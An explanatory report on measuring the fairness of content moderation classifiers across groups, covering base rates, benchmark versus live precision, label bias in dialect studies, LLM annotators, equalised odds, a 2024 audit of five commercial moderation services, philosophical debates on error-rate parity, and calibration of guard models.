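The last figure is close to the running example's 4.75, so the example's gap is plausible. The table describes comments *about* gay people, many of which presumably attack them, and doesn't measure how gay people write. The sample also isn't random, because Borkan and colleagues used models to preselect some of the comments for identity labelling so that annotators would often see identity content. If those models detected insults more easily than passing mentions, or the reverse, the shares would differ from those on the original sites.

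### From benchmark precision to live precision

Many benchmarks are half harmful and half benign, sometimes within every group, as in the audit of commercial moderation services by Hartmann and colleagues. Balancing each group this way makes error rates easy to compare, but it gives every group a base rate of 50%, so Chouldechova's theorem, which assumes that base rates differ, no longer applies.

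On such a benchmark, model Y has 94.1% precision in both groups and passes every parity test. On live traffic, its precision is 80% in group A and 45.7% in group B. Model X has equal precision in both groups on live traffic, but on the benchmark its precision is 94.1% in group A and 98.7% in group B. An evaluator who looked only at benchmark precision would conclude that Y treats the groups equally and X doesn't, when the opposite is true of their precision on live traffic.

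Balanced data also flatter precision. If the error rates carry over to live traffic, the correct figure for a base rate of p is

Precision = (1 − FNR) × p / [(1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of all posts that the model rightly flags, and the denominator is the share that it flags at all. With a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, this gives:

| Base rate | Precision | Wrong flags per right flag |
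|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 46% | 1.2 |
| 0.5% | 7% | 12.4 |

The last row is realistic for hate speech on a large platform, given the rates Tonneau and colleagues measured. A model that scores very well on a balanced benchmark could flag 12 harmless posts for every hateful one.

Some benchmark reports give precision without the error rates. The conversion then works with odds:

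Live precision odds = benchmark precision odds × live base-rate odds / benchmark base-rate odds

If half the items in a benchmark are harmful, its base-rate odds are 1. Model Y's precision on that benchmark is 94.1%, or odds of 16 to 1, which converts to the same 45.7% precision for group B as before.

Both formulas assume that only the proportions of harmful and benign content change, while the mix of content within each stays the same. This assumption is often false. For example, the benign half of a benchmark might contain equal numbers of everyday posts and crude but allowed posts. If the model flags 1% of the everyday posts and 9% of the crude ones, its false positive rate is 5%. If only a tenth of benign live posts are crude, the false positive rate on live posts is 1.8%. At a base rate of 0.5% and the same false negative rate, precision is then 18%, rather than the 7% implied by the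 benchmark's false positive rate. Precision could be lower in another group where people swear more.

*HateDay* shows how much measured performance can depend on the test data. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues tested several models on hand-written test cases, academic datasets and their random sample of tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 87.2% on the test cases, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the tweets. The low base rate of hate in the tweets explains some of that fall. But the models also confused hate with merely offensive language, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every sample, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese, so the same confusion could lower precision far more in one language than another. The academic datasets also emphasised different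 targets from those most often attacked on Twitter, which makes it hard to apply false negative rates from those datasets to Twitter.

It is therefore better to measure the false positive rate on live traffic and convert other figures only when necessary. Almost every post in a random sample is benign, so even a modest sample gives a usable estimate. Measuring the false negative rate this way requires labeling many more posts because so few are harmful, and evaluators may have to estimate it from a set with extra harmful posts.

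### When the labels are biased

All these figures depend on the labels being correct. Annotators might label group B's posts correctly but mistake 10% of group A's 8,000 benign posts for harmful ones, perhaps because they misread the group's slang. Then 800 posts would get the wrong label, and group A's recorded base rate would rise from 20% to 28%.

A model that copies these annotators makes no errors according to the evaluation, but in group A its true false positive rate is 10% and its true precision is 71%. A model that judged every post correctly would score worse, with an apparent false negative rate of 29%, because it would not flag 800 of the 2,800 posts the annotators labeled harmful.

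The mistake also makes the groups look more different than they are. It accounts for 8 of the 23 points in the recorded gap between base rates. If both groups really had a base rate of 5%, the same mistake would raise group A's recorded rate to 14.5% and create the entire gap. An operator could then cite Chouldechova's theorem to explain why group A's benign posts attract more flags, even though the annotators had created the difference in base rates on which the theorem depends. The theorem would still hold for the recorded labels, but it would not excuse the extra flags.

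Rare harms are especially vulnerable. At a true base rate of 0.5%, mislabelling just one benign post in 200 doubles the recorded rate.

If experts relabel a random sample from each group, the evaluator can estimate how often the annotators go wrong and correct the base rate. Let r be the recorded rate, e the share of benign posts labelled harmful, and m the share of harmful posts labelled benign. The true base rate is

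p = (r − e) / (1 − e − m)

For group A, this is (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 20%. To correct the model's error rates, the evaluator also has to know how often the model and the annotators make the same mistakes.

Label quality can vary between groups even without prejudice. In the 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. That review can correct tweets wrongly labeled hateful, but it can't find hateful tweets that all three annotators missed.

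### The dialect studies of 2019

Two studies from 2019 made label bias a central concern in moderation research. Label bias is still a problem, although the models those studies tested are long obsolete.

Sap and colleagues used the 2017 keyword dataset and another of about 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowdworkers. They used a statistical model of word use to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English or "white-aligned" English. The estimate for African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. They then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, the first classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The second classifier's corresponding rates for "abusive" were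 26.0% and 4.5%.

In the first dataset, the classifier wrongly cleared 7.9% of white-aligned tweets labelled hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of those in African American English. A single threshold usually produces this pattern of a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate for a group with a higher base rate. The error rates alone therefore don't show whether the classifiers added any bias of their own, since the labels might already have contained it.

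To test the labels, the researchers had separate sets of crowdworkers judge 1,351 tweets. With no information about dialect, workers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when the instructions gave the dialect and 30.1% when the researchers asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Each set of workers judged the same tweets, so the recorded base rate depended partly on what annotators knew. The experiment doesn't establish which rate is right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

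Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on five datasets and ran them on tweets by users who mostly wrote in one of the two dialects, 1.1 million tweets in one set and 14.5 million in the other. They compared how often each classifier flagged random samples from the two sets:

| Training data and category | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 keyword dataset, hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
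| 2017 keyword dataset, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 2018 dataset, hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 2018 dataset, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| 2017 harassment dataset | 3.2% | 2.3% |

These are flag rates, not false positive rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets. Flag rates differ whenever base rates do. Model X flags 20% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's, even though it is equally precise for both. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the 2018 dataset still classified 7.4% of those in African American English as hate, compared with 2.7% of the others. Among tweets with a reclaimed racial slur, most gaps narrowed and some reversed. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out real differences in how much abuse the two sets contained. Sap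 and colleagues instead assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

The evidence that the labels are biased is therefore strong, mainly because of the experiment, but neither study measured how much of the gap biased labels cause. Better labels may not be enough to fix the models, because a model can learn a false link between the dialect and abuse even from perfect labels, as *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out. An evaluation would at least expose this if the labels in its test set were accurate.

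Annotators' beliefs can bias base rates in opposite directions, depending on whether posts are grouped by author or by target. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Labels from such annotators would overstate the base rate of harmful content by Black authors and understate the base rate of attacks on Black people. The evaluation would then count some wrongful removals and some missed abuse as correct decisions.

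### Labels from language models

Evaluators increasingly use large language models as annotators, which makes labels cheap but doesn't make them neutral. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human annotators who had answered the same ten questions about each comment. Their method, Rasch measurement, separates how hateful a comment is from how readily a rater says so. For each step up the answer scale, it assumes

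log(odds of the more hateful answer) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's reluctance − height of the step

All nine models were less reluctant than the median human to label content harmful, so using them as annotators would tend to raise recorded base rates. Across 33 models, the more capable ones were generally more reluctant.

The researchers then added a term for the group that a comment targeted, using 5,990 comments. This term would be near zero for every group if a model applied the same standard to all of them. It differed significantly from zero in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models labelled comments about Muslims hateful more readily than expected, and they generally labelled comments about gay people hateful less readily than expected. For comments about Black people, the less capable models applied the label more readily than expected,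 and the more capable ones generally less readily. Replacing one annotator model with another could therefore change which group appears to have the higher base rate.

These results use the human ratings as the standard, so if most raters share a prejudice, a model without it will look biased. The comments were mostly in English. For Bangla, *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 texts covering 21 identity categories and found widespread bias and strong sensitivity to small prompt changes.

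If the annotator and the moderation model are the same language model, or closely related models, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and the evaluation will count those mistakes as correct decisions. An evaluator who uses machine labels should have people who know each group's language check a random sample of posts, including ones the annotator labeled benign.

### Comparing labellers' strictness

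Human labellers may also hold groups to different standards. Measuring their error rates against an expert's labels may not reveal this, because those rates also depend on how many easy cases each group has. Bakalar and colleagues instead use signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, to estimate the labellers' implied threshold for each group.

The theory supposes that each post gives a labeller an impression of harmfulness, called the signal, and that the labeller flags the post if the signal exceeds a personal cut-off, t. Signals from benign posts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Signals from harmful posts follow an identical curve with its mean at d′. The larger d′ is, the more easily labellers can tell the two kinds apart. Neither number is directly observable, but the error rates determine both. With Φ(z) as the share of a standard bell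 curve below z:

FPR = 1 − Φ(t), so t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

FNR = Φ(t − d′), so d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

The implied threshold then follows from Bayes' rule and the group's base rate p:

Implied threshold = 1 / [1 + (1 − p)/p × exp(−t × d′ + d′²/2)]

Imagine that labellers have model Y's error rates, 5% and 20%, in both groups.

1. A false positive rate of 5% puts t at 1.64.
2. A false negative rate of 20% puts d′ at 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.49.
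3. A signal exactly at the cut-off is therefore 2.7 times as likely to come from a harmful post as from a benign one.
4. In group A, the base-rate odds of 0.25 become 0.68, an implied threshold of 40%.
5. In group B, odds of 0.0526 become 0.143, an implied threshold of 12.5%.

So these labellers are much stricter with group B, even though their error rates are the same for both groups. They flag a post from B once it has a one in eight chance of being harmful, but flag a post from A only once the chance reaches two in five. Bakalar and colleagues also express this as a cost ratio, (1 − implied threshold) / implied threshold, which is how many false positives the labellers accept to avoid one false negative. It is about 1.5 for group A and 7 for group B. Labellers with model X's error rates would have much closer implied thresholds, 40% and 35%.

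Easy posts affect the implied threshold less than they affect the false positive rate. The 9,500 extra birthday greetings halve group B's false positive rate but lower its implied threshold only from 12.5% to 11.2%.

The base rate in the formula has to come from the posts labellers actually see. If it came from an audit set in which half the posts are harmful, the same error rates would give an implied threshold of 73% in both groups, and the difference in strictness would disappear.

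The method also depends on the two bell curves. If a group's posts are a mixture of the obviously harmful, the obviously benign and the ambiguous, the curves fit badly and the estimate is wrong. A low d′ is hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labellers may be careless. Carelessness towards one group would itself be a bias, but the implied threshold wouldn't reveal it if the extra mistakes went equally in both directions. The method treats the experts' labels as the truth, so it can't detect a bias if the experts misread a dialect in the same way as the labellers, or if the policy they apply is unfair to its speakers.

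## False positive and false negative rates by group

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful posts that it misses. Both rates group posts by whether they are actually harmful, which is also how users see the model's mistakes. Someone who posts a harmless joke or receives a threat already knows whether that post is harmful, so precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, is of little use to them.

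### What each rate tells users

The false positive rate is the chance that the model flags a benign post picked at random from the group. Under model X, someone in group A who writes 20 benign posts has a 64% chance of having at least one flagged, compared with 19% for someone in group B. These figures assume that errors fall randomly across a group's posts, but in practice they cluster. The model may repeatedly flag a user whose slang it misclassifies and never flag another member of the same group who mostly shares recipes, so the group's average rate may fit few of its members.

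The false negative rate is the chance that a given attack stays up, but it doesn't measure how many attacks there are. Suppose groups A and B are the people the posts are about. Models X and Y both miss 20% of the attacks on each group, which leaves 400 attacks on A online and 100 on B, four times as many for A. A report can show this difference by listing missed attacks as a share of all posts about each group, here 4% for A and 1% for B, next to the false negative rate.

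### Why equalised odds appeals

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires a model to flag the same share of every group's items. Even a perfect model fails demographic parity when base rates differ. If 20% of group A's posts and 5% of group B's are harmful, for example, a perfect model flags 20% and 5%. Equalised odds instead requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same for every group. A perfect model always meets this standard, and it gets easier to meet as a model improves, but a model that works well only for the majority fails.

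To check this standard, an auditor also needs to know only each item's group, its true label and whether the model flagged it. The auditor can therefore test a commercial service without seeing how it works.

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which equalises only the rate at which people who deserve the good outcome get it. In lending, this is the rate at which people who would repay get loans. In moderation, the good outcome depends on whose interests are considered. People who post want benign posts to stay up, which calls for equal false positive rates, while people under attack want harmful posts to come down, which calls for equal false negative rates. An operator that adopts equal opportunity therefore needs to specify which of the two rates it will equalise.

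Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds also gives decision makers an incentive to predict better, because it shifts the burden of poor prediction to them from the badly predicted group. In their example using American credit scores, a lender with a single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. Equal opportunity reduced this to 92.8% and equalised odds to 80.2%. Profit was lowest under equalised odds because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group that was hardest to predict, so it could recover the lost profit by predicting better.

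This applies only partly to moderation. A platform that makes its filter worse for one group to match another loses little money directly. Its users have harmless posts removed or see more abuse, and this affects the platform only if they leave or complain loudly enough.

Hardt and colleagues do not treat unequal error rates as proof of unfairness, and they construct two lending scenarios to show why. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership itself, which looks like profiling. In the other, it uses only a feature such as wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based only on those three things can find one score unfair and the other fair. Similarly, one moderation model might penalise a dialect while another responds to threats that are more common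 in one group. The two could have identical error tables, so someone would have to read the posts to tell them apart.

### An audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using equalised odds. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to five moderation services, using English text from four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit abuse, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen, which is partly machine-generated, contain mostly implicit hate, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs. They ran the error-rate tests in March and April and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

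| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
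| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

Google's service flagged more than half of the benign items in three of the four datasets. Perspective, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged almost none of the benign items in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Its false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 42.3% across datasets, so its error rate is hard to interpret unless the report names the test data.

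Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. Perspective scored a randomly chosen hateful ToxiGen item higher than a randomly chosen benign one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hateful content, but it would also have wrongly flagged more benign items.

The table's false negative rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen, 33.2%, looks wrong. Combined with the 5.6% false positive rate, it would give an accuracy of 80.6% on balanced data, but the paper reports 70.3%, which fits a false negative rate of about 54%. The paper also describes all its datasets as half hateful, but its accuracy figures for HateXplain imply that about 59% of the items are hateful. This second discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates, because each uses only the benign items or only the hateful ones.

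The audit covered posts mentioning eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. The services tended to flag too many benign posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most of them missed a lot of hate against disabled people, and hate against Asian and Latinx people was also missed more often, especially by Microsoft. Hartmann and colleagues give a summary score for each group but describe the error rates mostly in words. Without a full table of both rates for every group, readers cannot tell how large most of these gaps were.

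In the most extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen items about Jewish people, of which 200 were hateful and 200 benign. Even if it caught every hateful item, it must have flagged at least 185 benign ones, a false positive rate of at least 92.5%. It missed at most 15 hateful items, so its false negative rate was at most 7.5%. The flags carried almost no information, since only 48% to 52% of them were right, about what flagging at random would achieve. A report that gave only false negative rates would make this look like excellent protection for Jewish people.

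Hartmann and colleagues warn that comparing error rates assumes the groups' items are equally hard to classify. If one group has more borderline items, its error rates will be higher even if the service is unbiased. Suppose a service flags 2% of ordinary benign posts and 40% of borderline benign posts, whichever group they concern. If 5% of one group's benign posts are borderline and 25% of another's are, the false positive rates are 3.9% and 11.5%. Balancing the numbers of hateful and benign items, as the audit did, does not correct for this difference in difficulty.

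The audit includes some evidence on how far the warning applies to its own results. The researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from HateXplain and ToxiGen. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. A neutral sentence that mentions gay people is not borderline under any sensible policy, so harder material cannot explain all the wrong flags. But some of the "errors" were probably correct decisions. Depending on the service, the researchers judged 2% to 13% of the false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the false negatives to be harmless, and they were unsure about many more.

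These figures describe the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI released a new moderation model in September of that year, and Microsoft has been replacing Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety. Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun its part of the audit. The audit is still good evidence that widely used services can fail in these ways, but anyone choosing a service now needs fresh tests.

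### What the rates hide

Model Y has equal error rates across the two groups, but four in five of its flags are correct in group A and fewer than half are correct in group B. Neither error rate shows this difference. A moderator who reviews the flags may learn to distrust those on group B's posts and start approving real abuse.

Easy posts, such as the birthday greetings in the earlier example, can also create a gap between groups. If group A sends 8,000 of them, its false positive rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though the same number of its posts are wrongly removed.

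Under model Y, group B's rate is still 5%, so B now appears to have twice A's rate of wrongful flags, although the model treats every post as before. An operator required to equalize the rates would have to wrongly flag another 400 of A's posts, or eliminate half of B's wrongful flags and probably miss more abuse as a result. Bakalar and colleagues consider it clearly undesirable for a fairness assessment to depend on how many harmless messages a group sends. The diluted rate still correctly measures something narrower, the average risk per benign post. The number of wrongful flags per thousand members would not change when people send more greetings, but a platform can compute it only if it knows who belongs to each group. Another remedy is to reweight the groups to a common mix of content.

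Bakalar and colleagues also object to what an operator must do to equalise the rates. A single threshold usually gives the group with more harmful content a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate, so the operator has to be more lenient with that group and stricter with the other. (Unusual score distributions can reverse this pattern, but they have not seen that in practice.) If both kinds of error are equally bad in both groups, this leniency amounts to treating abuse as less serious when it comes from the group that produces more of it.

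The objection is stronger when the groups are defined by who is attacked. The group that receives the most abuse would get the most lenient threshold, so more attacks on its members would stay online to maintain parity with groups that are attacked less.

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate a simpler version of the argument with a hypothetical doctor, who treats every patient with more than a 20% chance of cancer because a missed cancer is four times as bad as needless chemotherapy. With their invented numbers, the doctor misses 22% of cancers in women and 43% in men. Both kinds of error harm the patient, so the 20% threshold is already the best one for each sex, and equalising these rates would harm at least one sex without helping the other.

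In moderation, by contrast, a more lenient threshold for group A does help some people. The group's benign members keep more of their posts, but the people its abusive members attack see more abuse. Neither threshold is best for everyone, as Bakalar and colleagues say of spam filters. The objection still holds in part, because equal error rates settle this conflict according to how common harm is in each group, when it should depend on how bad each error is for the people it affects. If wrongful removals do more damage in group A, that is a reason for leniency, but the operator should state it openly, and it would still apply if the base rates were equal.

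The other objection is that bad actors can exploit a parity rule. Suppose some members of group A post 2,000 more abusive posts, all so obvious that the model catches them. The group's false negative rate falls from 20% to 10%, since the model now misses 400 of 4,000 harmful posts. To bring the rate back to 20%, the operator would have to loosen the threshold until the model missed another 400, and the subtler abuse would get through first.

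This is mostly a danger for operators who adjust their thresholds automatically to maintain parity. A published report does not force anyone to change a threshold, but whoever assembles its test set can similarly lower either error rate by including more easy posts, even with no bad actors involved. Readers need to know how the evaluators chose the posts before they compare the rates.

### Whether a gap is unfair in itself

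These objections show that the rates can mislead. Philosophers have raised the more basic question of whether unequal rates would be unfair even if measured perfectly.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that they would not. Suppose a teacher grades each paper A or B, and 80% of the Bs are correct. Section 1 of the class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B. Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. If a B counts as a flag, the grading has the same pattern as model X, with equal precision, equal false negative rates and very unequal false positive rates.

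A student called Filbert, in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that being in section 2 made this four times as likely. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded him the same way there and a B would still have had a 20% chance of being wrong. If the teacher had been a little harsher in section 1 and given 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong, the false positive rate there would be 15%, still far below 40%. Yet Filbert would then be better off in section 2, because 25% of the Bs in section 1 would be wrong, compared with 20% in section 2. Long concludes that a gap between groups is not grounds for a complaint of unfairness if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

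How well this works for moderation depends on what changing groups would mean. If a model reads only the text, it gives the same post the same score whoever wrote it, so a gap in false positive rates between groups of authors must come from differences between their benign posts. Long's reply seems right where one group simply writes more posts close to the policy's line, because an author in that group would gain nothing by belonging to the other one and posting the same words.

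When the groups are dialects, however, changing groups changes the words. If the model removes someone's harmless remark because of its dialect, the same remark in the other dialect would have stayed up. That person therefore has the reason Filbert lacks to prefer the other group. Long could agree that this is unfair and attribute the unfairness to the score, which overstates the risk of posts in that person's dialect. That may well be the better diagnosis, but people often look for this error in the score because they noticed a gap in false positive rates.

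Long says that analogous arguments apply to false negative rates, but they apply less well to people who are attacked. Filbert's risk is 20% from the teacher's point of view because the teacher has only the grade to go on. A woman who receives a threat knows it is a threat, and the model is classifying the message, not her. The relevant probability for her is the false negative rate for attacks on people like her, which is the chance that the filter misses such a threat. If that rate is 40% for her group and 10% for another, she has a reason to wish the filter worked as well for her. The operator may have done nothing wrong, since attacks on her group may be subtler, but she is less well protected whether or not the difference is unfair.

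Long also argues that requiring equal false positive rates would lead to absurd recommendations. Suppose a court used reoffending scores to decide who gets a cash payment rather than who goes to jail. Equalising the rates would mean raising the score threshold for the group with the higher base rate, so some of its members would get nothing while people at the same risk in other groups got the money. Similarly, some moderation systems flag posts that suggest self-harm and offer the author a helpline. A higher false positive rate in one group means that more people in it who are fine see a helpline number, and equalising the rate would withhold help from some people in the group that needs it most. The same gap would be much more worrying if a flag led to a suspended account, so anyone reporting false positive rates has to say what happens when a post is flagged.

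Long suggests that equal rates seem fair because people are thinking of a lottery. If 150 people qualify for a trip and 30 must stay behind, each should have the same one-in-five chance of staying behind, whatever their sex. But the organisers of a lottery know that everyone qualifies, whereas moderators don't know which flagged posts are benign. If they did, they would restore them.

He allows that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Wrongful detentions may do more damage to a community when there are many, which would justify more leniency towards that community. This point is important for moderation because, although removing one reply to an abusive post is a nuisance to the person who wrote the reply, people may stop answering abuse at all if a filter removes enough of these replies.

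In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden tested the statistical criteria for fairness on a case designed so that the predictor is indisputably fair. People are randomly assigned to two rooms, each carrying a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in. In room 1, ten coins have a 90% chance of heads and ten have a 10% chance. In room 2, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. But the expected false positive and false negative rates are both 10% in room 1 and 40% in room 2, and precision is 90% in room 1 and 60% in room 2. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require any of these measures to be equal across groups. Calibration within groups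 is the only criterion he examined that he does not rule out as a requirement.

The example is convincing, and it works even when base rates are equal. But the coins in room 2 are inherently hard to predict, and no amount of effort would change that. A post is already harmful or benign when the model reads it, and the model's uncertainty often has a fixable cause, such as too little training data in a language. Error rates of 10% in English and 40% in Bengali might mean that Bengali posts are harder to judge, or that the operator spent less on them. Hedden's case rules out treating the gap as unfair by definition, but it gives no reason to assume that the gap is fair.

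In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends a weaker claim that neither example refutes. She notes that different settings call for different balances between the two errors. Airport security tolerates many needless searches to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. Applying the airport's balance to one race and the court's to another would be unfair. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and calls equality of these ratios error ratio parity.

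Hellman accepts that unequal ratios do not prove that anyone weighed the two kinds of error differently for different groups. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met, a court applying its usual standards should free far more of them than if it had good evidence against each one. But she argues that unequal ratios are a reason to investigate, especially when one of the groups has suffered discrimination. The data may be biased against that group, or they may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the algorithm then carries into a new setting.

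Both concerns apply to moderation. The dialect studies gave strong evidence of the first, bias in the labels. The second would arise if a group received so much abuse that its members often replied in anger. Some of those replies would break the rules, so the group's base rate as authors really would be higher. Its members' benign posts would then attract more flags, partly because other people had abused them.

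Her measure needs a more exact definition before anyone can put it in a report. She defines it as a ratio of the two error rates, but the ten guilty people per innocent one are a ratio of counts, and so are the comparisons in her worked example of an exam. In the running example, the two versions give opposite verdicts:

| | Group A, both models | Group B, model X | Group B, model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
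| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Wrong flags per missed post | 1 | 1 | 4.75 |

Model Y passes the version of Hellman's test that uses error rates but fails the version that uses error counts, and model X does the reverse. This does not depend on the particular numbers, because any model with equal precision and equal false negative rates across groups has the same number of wrong flags per missed post in every group. Choosing a version of the test therefore means choosing between X and Y again. Both versions also ignore the overall level of error. A model with error rates of 1% and 4% in one group and 10% and 40% in another passes by rates, although its error rates are ten times as high in the second group.

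Hellman also disagrees with the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that a crime-prediction tool should be judged by its effect on a minority group as a whole, including potential victims as well as the people it scores. If an exam wrongly gives well-prepared men low grades, she says, men who didn't take it may face less competition for jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who did. On her view, protecting some Black users from abuse would not make up for wrongly removing other Black users' posts.

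The case for Huq's approach is stronger in moderation than in her exam, because the same people often write posts and receive abuse. A user who gets threats every week might gladly accept losing a harmless post now and then in return for a stricter filter, but another member of the same group, who posts a lot and rarely gets threats, might not. Neither can judge from a single net figure for the group whether that trade is worthwhile for them.

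## Precision, calibration and the implied threshold by group

A moderator reviewing content sees a flag, perhaps with a score, and has to decide how far to trust it. Precision, calibration and the implied threshold are all relevant to that decision because they measure how often content is harmful given the model's output.

### How often a flag is right

Under model Y, a moderator who judges every post correctly will uphold 80% of the flags on group A's posts and 45.7% of those on group B's. If everyone with a flagged post appealed, 20% of group A's appeals and 54% of group B's should therefore succeed, so a gap of that size would not show that the appeals body favours group B. Precision also helps an operator decide what a flag should trigger. Automatic removal is hard to defend when more than half of the flags are wrong, but sending the same posts to a human reviewer may be reasonable.

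Precision does not measure how much harmful content a model misses. A model that flagged only the 50 most blatant posts in group B, 49 of them harmful, would have a precision of 98% and would miss 451 of the group's 500 harmful posts.

Precision also rises and falls with the base rate. Suppose a harassment campaign doubles group B's base rate to 10% while model Y's error rates stay at 5% and 20%. Precision for the group rises from 45.7% to 64%. A quarterly report would show an improvement even though the model was no better and missed twice as much abuse.

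*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) classes precision, like the false positive rate, as an infra-marginal statistic, so precision can differ between groups even when every score is accurate. Suppose the scores are accurate and two groups have 1,000 flagged posts each. In the first group, 800 posts score 0.9 and 200 score 0.6, so precision is 84%. In the second, 200 score 0.9 and 800 score 0.6, so precision is 66%. Closing such a gap can have serious drawbacks.

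To raise the second group's precision to 84%, the operator would have to stop flagging 750 of that group's 800 posts that score 0.6, and 450 of those 750 are harmful. The operator would still be flagging every post with the same score from the first group. A precision gap is therefore worth warning reviewers about, but it is a poor reason to change which posts the model flags.

### What a score means in each group

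An evaluator can check whether a score means the same thing in every group by sorting each group's items into score bands and comparing the average score in each band with the share of items that are harmful. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap across bands, weighted by the number of items in each. An ECE of 10% means the scores are off by about ten percentage points on average.

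Studies of moderation models often compute expected calibration error (ECE) from the model's confidence in its own decision, which can hide a bias against a group. A flagged post with a harm score of 0.9 and a passed post with a score of 0.1 both count as 90% confident, so they are averaged together. Suppose a group has equal numbers of each, and 80% of the flags and 100% of the passes are right. Average accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero. Yet the model overstates the chance of harm by ten percentage points for both the flagged and the passed posts. A report on groups should compute calibration from the harm score itself. This still measures the score against the labels, so it cannot detect bias the model has learned from them.

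### Calibration of current guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models that screen a chatbot's input and output. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' replies, at 11.4%. The models tended to be overconfident, and several made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

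WildGuard classified prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training well, but it was poorly calibrated on them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, while its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the text. Llama-Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Liu and colleagues did not compare social groups or languages, but a model whose calibration varies this much between chatbots could easily have the same problem with dialects.

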